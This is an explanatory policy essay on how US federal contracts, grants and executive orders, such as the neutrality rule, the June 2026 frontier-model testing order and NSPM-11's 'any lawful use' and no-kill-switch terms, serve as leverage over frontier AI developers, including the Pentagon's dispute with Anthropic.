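# Federal contracts and funding conditions as leverage over frontier AI developers

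## How federal money reaches AI developers and how conditions are attached

The United States government buys artificial intelligence from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Civilian agencies use their models to clear backlogs of forms and modernize old computer code, and the armed forces run them on classified networks. Like any large customer, the government sets terms, which can extend beyond price and delivery to how a model answers political questions or which uses its developer may refuse. A procurement condition is a requirement that a company must meet to win a government contract, keep it or collect payment under it. A funding condition is a similar requirement in a grant or loan.

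Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that a federal customer's preferences can become contract requirements without any action by Congress. These requirements apply only to companies that agree to them, whereas a law applies to every company within its scope. What the government can get a developer to do by paying it depends a good deal on who signs the agreement, what kind of agreement it is, and how the model reaches the official who uses it. The same is true of what happens when the developer does not want the money.

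### From executive order to supplier

Executive Order 14319 shows how the federal government can attach conditions to the AI it buys. President Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agency heads to buy only large language models (LLMs, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order binds only executive branch officials, so it gave OpenAI and Google no new duty when it was signed. Its opening section warns against regulating how models work "in the private marketplace" and bases the rule on the government's position as a buyer.

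The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, had 120 days to write instructions and took about three weeks longer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into every new solicitation or order for an LLM, and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The memorandum binds agencies but not companies, and it lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

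Each agency then writes its own policy. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is an acquisition letter dated May 8, about eight weeks after OMB's deadline. It requires the department's contracting officers, who have authority to sign for the government, to insert an attached clause into new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. They should also add the clause to existing contracts where practicable, no later than when the department uses an option to extend them. The letter excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories, so for now the rule does not cover a good part of the department's research.

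Agencies can depart from a presidential order when they write their contract clauses, so a developer that sells to two agencies may face different terms. Trump's order called for contract terms that charge a vendor the cost of decommissioning its model if an agency terminates the contract for noncompliance. The Department of Energy's clause has no such term, but it does require the system's compliance to be re-verified, normally every year, which OMB's memorandum does not. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, included decommissioning costs in its AI clause but capped them at 25% of the affected order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

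A company takes on a duty of its own only when it signs a contract containing the clause or agrees to add the clause to an existing contract. If it then fails to meet that duty, the Department of Energy can send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the failure. After that, the department may withhold payment, suspend use of the system, record the failure in the company's performance ratings or terminate the contract.

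The duty can extend beyond the company that signs the federal contract. Flowdown is a contractor's obligation to pass a term on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The Department of Energy requires it for subcontractors "at all tiers", but Will reports that GSA's clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Even where no flowdown rule applies, the main contractor has a reason to demand promises from its suppliers. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A fault in a supplier's model could make the contractor's own certification untrue. As Tillipman notes, a developer without a federal contract can therefore still face federal requirements, because a customer that has one passes them along. The developer's obligation is then to the customer, under a commercial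 deal the developer was free to turn down.

National security systems, broadly those used for intelligence and military operations, fall outside OMB's memorandum. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports that in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usage policy forbids.

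### Contracts, other transactions, schedules and grants

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook of standard procedures and clauses that agencies supplement with their own. A contractor that thinks the government has misread a term normally has to keep working and seek relief afterwards, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act. A developer that objects to how an agency uses its model would therefore normally get relief only after the agency has used it that way.

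Formal changes to these rules go through public comment, which is slow. An agency can act faster by issuing a class deviation, a decision to depart from its purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts before any formal rulemaking. Deviations have recently become a common way to make purchasing policy because the administration is rewriting the entire FAR and wants agencies to apply the new text immediately. The Department of Commerce (2025) replaced fourteen procurement memoranda with a single class deviation covering all the revised parts. GSA took two rounds of comment on drafts of its AI clause and then, Will reports, issued it as a deviation effective October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow at a date not yet known. Contracting officers could use the clause before the effective date, and they can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

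An other transaction agreement is a more flexible instrument, common in defense prototyping, that is exempt from most FAR rules and from the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman stresses that the parties have termination rights and remedies only to the extent that they negotiated them. This flexibility lets a developer negotiate limits on use that a standard contract would not offer, though the Pentagon can refuse them. Outsiders often cannot tell which instrument a deal uses. When OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, it used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably and published only parts of the text.

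GSA also runs the Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk describes as a long-term, government-wide contract that agencies use to buy commercial goods and services from pre-approved vendors. Agencies that order from the schedule do not have to negotiate from scratch, so a clause that GSA adds to it can reach orders from many agencies at once. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA intended to add its AI clause in a schedule update planned for November 6, 2026.

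Grants and other financial assistance support work that the recipient carries out for a public purpose, rather than buying a product for the government. They have their own rules, and a condition on contracts does not automatically cover them. For example, the Department of Energy's ban on certain foreign drones, *Prohibition on Acquiring Unmanned Aircraft Systems from Covered Foreign Entities* (2026), combined three letters, one each for contracts, financial assistance and other transactions. The department's letter on neutral AI is only an acquisition letter, so it places no obligations on a university that studies language models on a Department of Energy grant.

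### Three routes from developer to agency

The simplest route is a direct agreement. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each with a ceiling, or maximum value, of $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks as well as generate text. The four awards would total $800 million if the office exercised every option, which was not guaranteed (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). Google's announcement also called its award a "$200 million-ceiling contract" (Kelly, 2025). According to Tillipman, Anthropic's award was a two-year other-transaction agreement for a prototype, so its terms on use and termination were those the company and the Pentagon had written into it.

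Civilian agencies have mostly bought AI through OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating one price for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the Multiple Award Schedule. A day later it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency (Government Executive, 2025). Anthropic matched the price that month, and Google and xAI offered lower ones. Charges for actual use, measured in tokens (small units of text), have since replaced two of these four introductory offers. GSA lists the current terms in *Buy SI*, a price list whose title uses the agency's new label for AI, "super intelligence".

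| Developer | First OneGov price, 2025 | Terms on GSA's list, November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% discount on tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% discount on tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Threatening to withhold payment gives an agency very little leverage on a one-dollar order, but more under the new agreements, where it pays for what it uses. These agreements have no minimum purchase, so an agency can also stop using a model it dislikes. GSA included its AI terms and conditions on government data in the OpenAI agreement.

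Agencies can also get a model through another company's product. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) directs agencies that build their own tools to access Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, two cloud services that host models from several developers. The military has used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Palantir is a data-analysis company that works as an integrator, combining other firms' technology into a finished system. In these cases the government contracts with the cloud firm or the integrator, which has a separate commercial agreement with the developer. Each agreement may give different rights over the same model. Vought concedes that when agencies buy this way, how much they can learn about a model, or get changed in it, depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate through the middleman.

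Rules also differ on when they cover a model embedded in another product. The Department of Energy cites Microsoft Office as an example of a common commercial product that may be exempt because AI is a minor element in it. GSA's clause explicitly covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature. An assistant inside a word processor could plausibly be covered or exempt, depending on which agency buys it.

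### The government's powers as a buyer

The government can usually end a FAR contract early for its own reasons without breaching it, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. This is called termination for convenience. The government pays for the work already done but, as a rule, not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. A private customer that backs out early will often owe damages for breach. Termination for convenience makes every condition easier to impose, because an agency can end the contract even if it cannot prove a violation.

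Termination for default is the harsher form, used when a contractor has failed to perform. It can leave the contractor liable for costs and with a bad record that other agencies will see. In OMB's neutrality rule, Vought told agencies to label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that a vendor's refusal to correct a violation would support termination for default.

Officials also have leverage before they award a contract. A contracting officer must first find the bidder "responsible", meaning roughly that it has the means, record and integrity to do the job. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary program under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. Tillipman argues that an officer could consider whether a developer had joined, so long as participation bore on matters such as security or performance. An agency could also make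 participation a factor in evaluating bids, either by disqualifying bidders that stayed out or by giving a better rating to those that took part. Tillipman thinks the rating is often the stronger tool at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone has announced a requirement.

The government's most severe option is to exclude a developer from federal work. Agencies can suspend or debar a firm from federal contracting, typically for fraud or other serious misconduct. Separate statutes, one for the Pentagon and one for the government at large, let officials designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that it endangers government systems. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused its terms, and Anthropic went to court. A designation can cost a developer more than its own federal contracts, because the integrators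 and cloud firms that serve the government may have to drop its models from that work.

### Conditions on the product and conditions on the company

The neutrality rule applies to what the government buys. OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Will reports that GSA's clause likewise excludes a contractor's internal tools if the government neither receives nor uses them, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Because these conditions apply to the product, a developer can in principle meet them with a special version for federal customers and sell something different to everybody else.

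A developer may not bother to make a separate version for the government. Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate federal line, so the rule changed the commercial market. Language models may not follow this pattern, because a developer can change some of a model's behavior for one customer with written instructions and filters, without training a new model.

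A company condition concerns how the firm behaves in general, including in work unrelated to the contract. One example is the certifications about diversity programs that the administration began to demand of contractors in 2025, which have led to lawsuits over what the government may require of contractors. The clearest example for AI is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026. It directs defense and intelligence agencies, where the law allows, to terminate contracts with firms that show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts in which such a firm is only a subcontractor. A firm could not satisfy such a condition by offering the government a separate version of its model.

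## The view that purchasing power can govern frontier AI

A customer that can make a company change its general conduct is doing something close to regulation. Some policy groups think the federal government should deliberately use its purchasing power this way, and some procurement lawyers expect this to happen whether or not anyone plans it. Legislation has moved more slowly. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that bills requiring tests of advanced models before release were still only proposals in July 2026. By then, agencies were buying models from most of the leading developers.

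CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, made an early version of the argument in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024). It modeled its proposal on federal cybersecurity, where suppliers have to meet security standards to win contracts. CSET wanted the government to sort AI systems by risk and require compliance audits only for the riskier ones, because audits are expensive. Outside auditors would do much of the auditing, but the government would give final approval. The government would also use contracts to encourage suppliers to report AI incidents, and to require reporting if necessary.

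In April 2024, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird's *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* proposed amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to address AI risks. They worked with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, and worried mainly about agencies using faulty systems to deliver public services. Agencies would get a standard questionnaire for planning AI purchases, more guidance on evaluating vendors before an award, and possibly a government-wide certification for responsible AI. Both proposals built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

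CSET also claimed that federal buying spreads good practice well beyond government. It wrote that the federal government's buying power had made its cybersecurity framework the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. It cites a summary of public comments by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the framework. Private companies could adopt the framework for free without bidding on a contract, so its popularity may owe as much to its usefulness as to federal money.

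### Three pathways from preference to requirement

Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, applied the argument to frontier models in June 2026. She forecasts that agencies will turn a nominally voluntary program for testing frontier models into a condition of doing federal business. She also criticizes the system she describes, but that criticism is separate from her forecast. She sees three ways the change could happen.

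The most formal pathway is a statute, in which Congress tells agencies what they may buy. Congress has not done this for frontier testing, and she concedes that it may never do so. The executive branch can also act alone, as it did when agencies put the neutrality rule from Trump's order into their contract clauses. The informal pathway needs no general rule, because one agency can write participation in the testing program into the criteria for a single purchase, or a main contractor can demand it from the developer whose model it uses.

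Informal terms often start as an advantage for bidders who meet them. For example, an agency might give a better technical rating to any bidder whose model has gone through government testing. Participation is voluntary, but a developer that stays out starts every competition at a disadvantage, and after losing a few it will probably join. Once all the serious bidders have joined, the agency loses little by making participation compulsory, because the requirement no longer excludes anyone it wants to buy from. Tillipman calls the advantage a "discriminator" and the minimum requirement a "floor", and she expects discriminators to become floors.

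Agencies have their own reasons to favor developers that take part in central testing. Few agencies can assess a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves, and no official wants to have chosen the model behind a major breach. If a breach does happen, the official can cite the central test to defend the choice. Tillipman therefore expects participation to count in a developer's favor even when no solicitation mentions it.

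### Accessibility, cloud security and defense contractors

Three older programs support the forecast. All three eventually became binding on federal suppliers, but the evidence that they changed what private customers could buy is much weaker.

Congress added Section 508, the accessibility requirement, to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986, with no real means of enforcement. It amended the section in 1998, and agencies had to apply the resulting standards to new purchases from June 2001. Vendors began to document how far each product met the standards. According to Tillipman, other public bodies and large companies then started asking for the same documents. This is her best example for the claim that federal buying can reshape a commercial market, but she doesn't say how many products changed. Private companies were also facing lawsuits under the Americans with Disabilities Act, so federal buying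 was not the only pressure on vendors.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve the security of cloud services. Tillipman notes that it quickly became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Its effect on private customers is harder to find. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government work, whereas vendors of accessible software found a separate federal product line too expensive to maintain. Some of the security improvements presumably carry over to the commercial regions, but a company that buys ordinary cloud storage does not automatically get the federal version.

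The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires defense contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on how agencies handle such information. The Pentagon announced the certification in 2019, but industry objections narrowed it and delayed it for years. The current contract clause took effect in November 2025. CMMC governs contractors' own networks, and a company can often comply by keeping its defense work on a separate network. It is good evidence that the Pentagon can change how its suppliers operate, but almost no evidence that it can change the products they make for other customers.

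The precedents also developed slowly. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a rule that takes eleven or fifteen years to take full effect would come many model generations too late. The neutrality rule suggests that agencies can now move faster, because less than ten months passed between Trump's signature and the Department of Energy's contract clause.

Testing before release supports Tillipman's argument better than cloud security does in one respect. A developer cannot meet a testing requirement with a special federal version, because the government examines the model before ordinary customers get it. If the developer then fixes a problem or delays the launch, all of those customers are affected too.

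### The testing agreements and the June 2026 order

The government was testing frontier models well before it tied testing to anything it bought. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The agreements let it evaluate the companies' models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The Congressional Research Service points out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

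In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI models. Tillipman treats the memorandum as an early sign that federal buyers will rely on central testing. The memorandum puts no duty on developers, but it helps the people who test models work more closely with the people who buy them.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave national security officials the leading role. They had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' capability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The officials also had to design a voluntary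 framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets that threshold. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

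The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, and public release usually comes later. The delay before a model reaches the open market can therefore exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign that draft in front of technology executives, but the White House canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

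The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute behind it, and the order cites none. Contracts appeal to people who believe in purchasing power because an agency does not need licensing authority to prefer one bidder over another.

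The order also ties the new label to the distribution of models. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A developer that wants those customers has a reason to take part even if no contract requires it.

OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order, and Anthropic called it an important step. Tillipman attributes some of this enthusiasm to procurement. The big developers were already federal suppliers, wanted more federal work, and had just seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. She adds that agreeing to a voluntary system is a good way to prevent a mandatory one. That second motive doesn't fit OpenAI's public position well. The law firm Haug Partners reports in *AI Regulation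 in Development* that OpenAI responded to the order by calling for mandatory evaluations, so it may have cooperated simply because it favors government testing.

### The framework since August 2026

Officials met the August 1 deadline for the framework but did not make it public. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The largest developers got to read it, but according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

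The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was redacted. The two sides reached an agreement that month about producing documents. But in November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

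This secrecy makes it hard to check whether Tillipman's forecast is coming true. In June she did not name any solicitation that asked bidders to take part in the framework. Any agency could now add such a request to its evaluation criteria with little public notice, and she warned that the contest would be spread across thousands of solicitations and clauses. Her forecast that participation will eventually become a minimum requirement for federal work therefore remains unconfirmed.

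In the summer of 2026, the strongest pressure on developers came from export controls and a government request to limit a release, rather than from federal contracts. In May, *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) still described contracts as the administration's means of influence over developers. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access until the department lifted the controls about three weeks later. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch.

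*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. If they are correct, Tillipman was right that "voluntary" would not stay voluntary, but her explanation is incomplete, because the government used a legal power that applies to a company whether or not it sells to agencies. OpenAI's caution over GPT-5.6 may have had more to do with what had just happened to Anthropic's models than with hope of winning contracts.

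The administration has also obtained promises without buying anything. On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord, which Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up board committees to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that codifying the steps in law may make sense later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The commitment so far depends on the companies' word, but agencies could plausibly start asking bidders for proof of the audits, which would again be the informal pathway.

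### Objections to a secret standard

Tillipman thinks procurement can make testing compulsory, but she objects to testing against a secret threshold. The NSA's director can designate a model whether or not its developer asked for a decision. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a legally enforceable right. A company that loses a contract could challenge the published terms of the competition, but it might never see the benchmark that put it at a disadvantage.

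She accepts that the test questions have to stay confidential, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes instead that the government publish the general method and what the designation means, and let accredited outside assessors do some of the testing. CAISI would run the public standard, and the NSA would supply classified details about threats in an annex.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centers assess the models while the government makes the final decision, as in FedRAMP. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because there are no public ones.

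CAISI has become a weaker candidate for the job since Trump signed the June order. Officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, as Tillipman noted at the time. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. The White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

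Agencies can make participation in the framework a purchasing condition despite the secrecy, because a contracting officer can ask whether a developer took part without knowing where the threshold lies. But the secrecy makes the answer less informative. A covered designation marks a model as unusually capable at cyber operations, and Tillipman stresses that it is a risk label, not a seal of approval. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so even if every agency required participation, buyers would not learn from it whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would evade its developer's control.

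### Developers with a larger private market

Tillipman argues that contractors rarely walk away from the government and instead lobby, sue and bargain over terms. Frontier developers might behave differently because most of their customers are private, so they could give up federal sales and still have a very large business. Haug Partners doubts that developers competing frantically for market share will pause for a 30-day review unless participation brings them enough in return.

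The earlier programs worked even though the companies involved, like AI developers, sold mostly to private customers. Software companies adapted to Section 508 and cloud companies went through FedRAMP because the federal business was worth more to them than the cost of meeting its conditions. An AI developer has to make the same comparison, and federal work can bring in a substantial amount of money even if it is a small part of the developer's revenue.

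Giving government testers access to a model before release is fairly cheap, but a month's delay holds back sales to every customer, so its cost rises as the private market grows. The delay costs a developer little if it would have spent those weeks on its own final checks, but could cost it a lot if it is racing a rival to release. Haug's objection is therefore strong against long reviews and weaker against testing that runs alongside the developer's own preparations.

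A developer that refuses federal terms can also lose private business, and not only from the cloud companies and integrators that serve agencies. Some banks, hospitals and utilities may want the early access that the June order offers to trusted partners. If these customers come to value models that have gone through federal testing, they would push developers toward the government's process. According to Tillipman, this happened with accessibility documents, but it is much harder to repeat with a framework that the customers cannot read.

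The content of a condition seems to matter as much as the money behind it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on military use in February 2026 and accepted the consequences, yet in June it welcomed an order that could delay its releases. Anthropic had already argued publicly that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, so a month of government testing involved little that it opposed.

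## The view that the government, as customer, should set the terms of use

The Trump administration has also used contracts to stop developers from limiting what the government does with their models. In its view, the military should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. Elected officials and commanders answer for military decisions, so a supplier should not be able to veto those decisions. Soldiers also need to know that a system they rely on will not change or stop working because its maker has reconsidered.

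Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put this view into an AI strategy for the Pentagon on January 9, 2026, and President Trump extended it to the intelligence agencies on June 5 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Between those dates, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense he had no doubt that the memorandum came out of that dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

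### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War's strategy memorandum (2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which delay is the main danger. He considers it a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," in which an AI system's behavior doesn't fully match what people intend.

Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had until July 8 to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order has no exception for small purchases, and it appears to cover models the military gets through an integrator such as Palantir.

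The term changes what the contract permits, but not how the model behaves. A model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them after the developer signs. Whether the developer then has to supply a more compliant version depends on the rest of the contract.

The strategy also changes how the Pentagon picks its suppliers. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". He gave the same status to benchmarks for "model objectivity", which the Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to write. He did not call safety a primary criterion. He also told program managers to insist on designs that let the department replace components without the main contractor's help. If the department can easily replace a model, it has less reason to accept the developer's conditions.

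### The case against a supplier's veto

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, argued this position in a brief supporting the government in Anthropic's case before the federal appeals court in Washington. Its chief legal affairs officer wrote that decisions about warfighting must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials" (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). In her view, a company that sells to the armed forces and presents itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology.

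Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has comparable power over the executives who write a usage policy. This part of the argument has support well beyond the administration. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, says experts from both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to be accountable for military AI. He adds that this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

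"Any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, lists the developer, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates, and thinks Congress should set the limits. Until it does, the department's own lawyers will usually make the first judgment, which outsiders may never hear about, so officials will be accountable for staying within limits they have largely set themselves.

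AFPI's other argument is that the military runs a risk whenever a vendor can withhold or change technology the military depends on, even if the vendor does not intend sabotage (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This seems right for a supplier that can cut off a system mid-operation. It is less convincing for a written limit, because a commander knows the limit beforehand and can plan to use another model for the excluded task. Written limits need interpreting, though, and an officer under time pressure may not be sure whether one covers a particular use. O'Neill counts this kind of uncertainty as a supply chain concern in its own right.

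Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On that reasoning, the Pentagon could fairly end a contract with a developer that refuses its terms and buy from another. The administration went much further with Anthropic. It also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A customer's right to choose its supplier does not justify that ban, which would need a further argument about security.

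### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. It replaces a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. Like the order on ideological neutrality, it binds officials, who must write its requirements into contracts.

Its central demand concerns control of a system after delivery. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

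The memorandum's wording covers what a company can do, regardless of what it intends. A contract can forbid a developer from switching off a model, but the developer can still do it if the model runs on the developer's servers. An agency that took the memorandum literally would have to run the model on computers outside the developer's control.

The rule on modifications may be harder to apply. Developers update their models often, and a change that fixes a security flaw can also alter how a model answers. Trump's memorandum doesn't define a material modification, so a tighter safety filter might count as one. Officials will have to approve such changes quickly if the Pentagon is also going to get new models within 30 days of release.

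NSPM-11 orders the termination of contracts, for default as well as for convenience, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thinks the order targets companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is very likely the purpose, but the provision never mentions usage policies. The memorandum's policies also require AI to be reliable and controllable and forbid AI that embeds ideological bias, so a developer that had accepted "any lawful use" could still lose its contracts for violating one of these requirements.

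The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal would not be enough. But the memorandum doesn't specify a number of incidents or a period over which to count them, and it includes no procedure for a company to contest the finding. The order extends to subcontractors, so an integrator could lose its own contract because of the developer whose model it uses. This gives the integrator a strong reason to change models early. Tillipman told Breaking Defense that the government clearly wanted an easier way to get rid of contractors and subcontractors, and that she was waiting to see what this would look like in a contract clause.

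Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year for reasons that include urgent operational needs, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other critical work. They must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. Breaking Defense linked this provision to the NSA, which was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude Mythos while the administration tried to remove the company from federal work.

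By allowing waivers, the government in effect admits that it sometimes needs a developer it would rather punish. Threatening to end a contract is less effective when the agency has no good substitute. Trump's memorandum is meant to fix this by giving agencies 120 days to change their purchasing processes so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. Tillipman thinks dependence on single suppliers worried the administration more than the Anthropic lawsuits did.

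### What has followed from the deadlines

Most of NSPM-11's deadlines fell on September 3 or October 3, 2026. The items due in September included a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, a plan for computing resources and an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Those due in October included the changes to purchasing, a strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing AI systems.

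Officials do not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09, or any of the other documents, by early December. They may have finished some without publishing them, since the annex is classified by design and the testing methods go to the White House for review before publication, "where appropriate". Developers that must sell under these policies will know more about them than the public does only if agencies choose to share them.

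The directive matters for "any lawful use" because it is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. The department established it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. According to Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite, the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a defined area and allow for termination. NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

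A developer that accepts "any lawful use" may be relying on the directive to rule out the uses that worry it most. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, it can adopt those uses without changing the contract. Shanahan expected "a lot of fingers crossed" at technology companies while they waited for the new version. He thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul.

### Which developers have accepted the term

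In the deal it announced in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, though it said the agreement also protected its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses and insisted on keeping its two limits.

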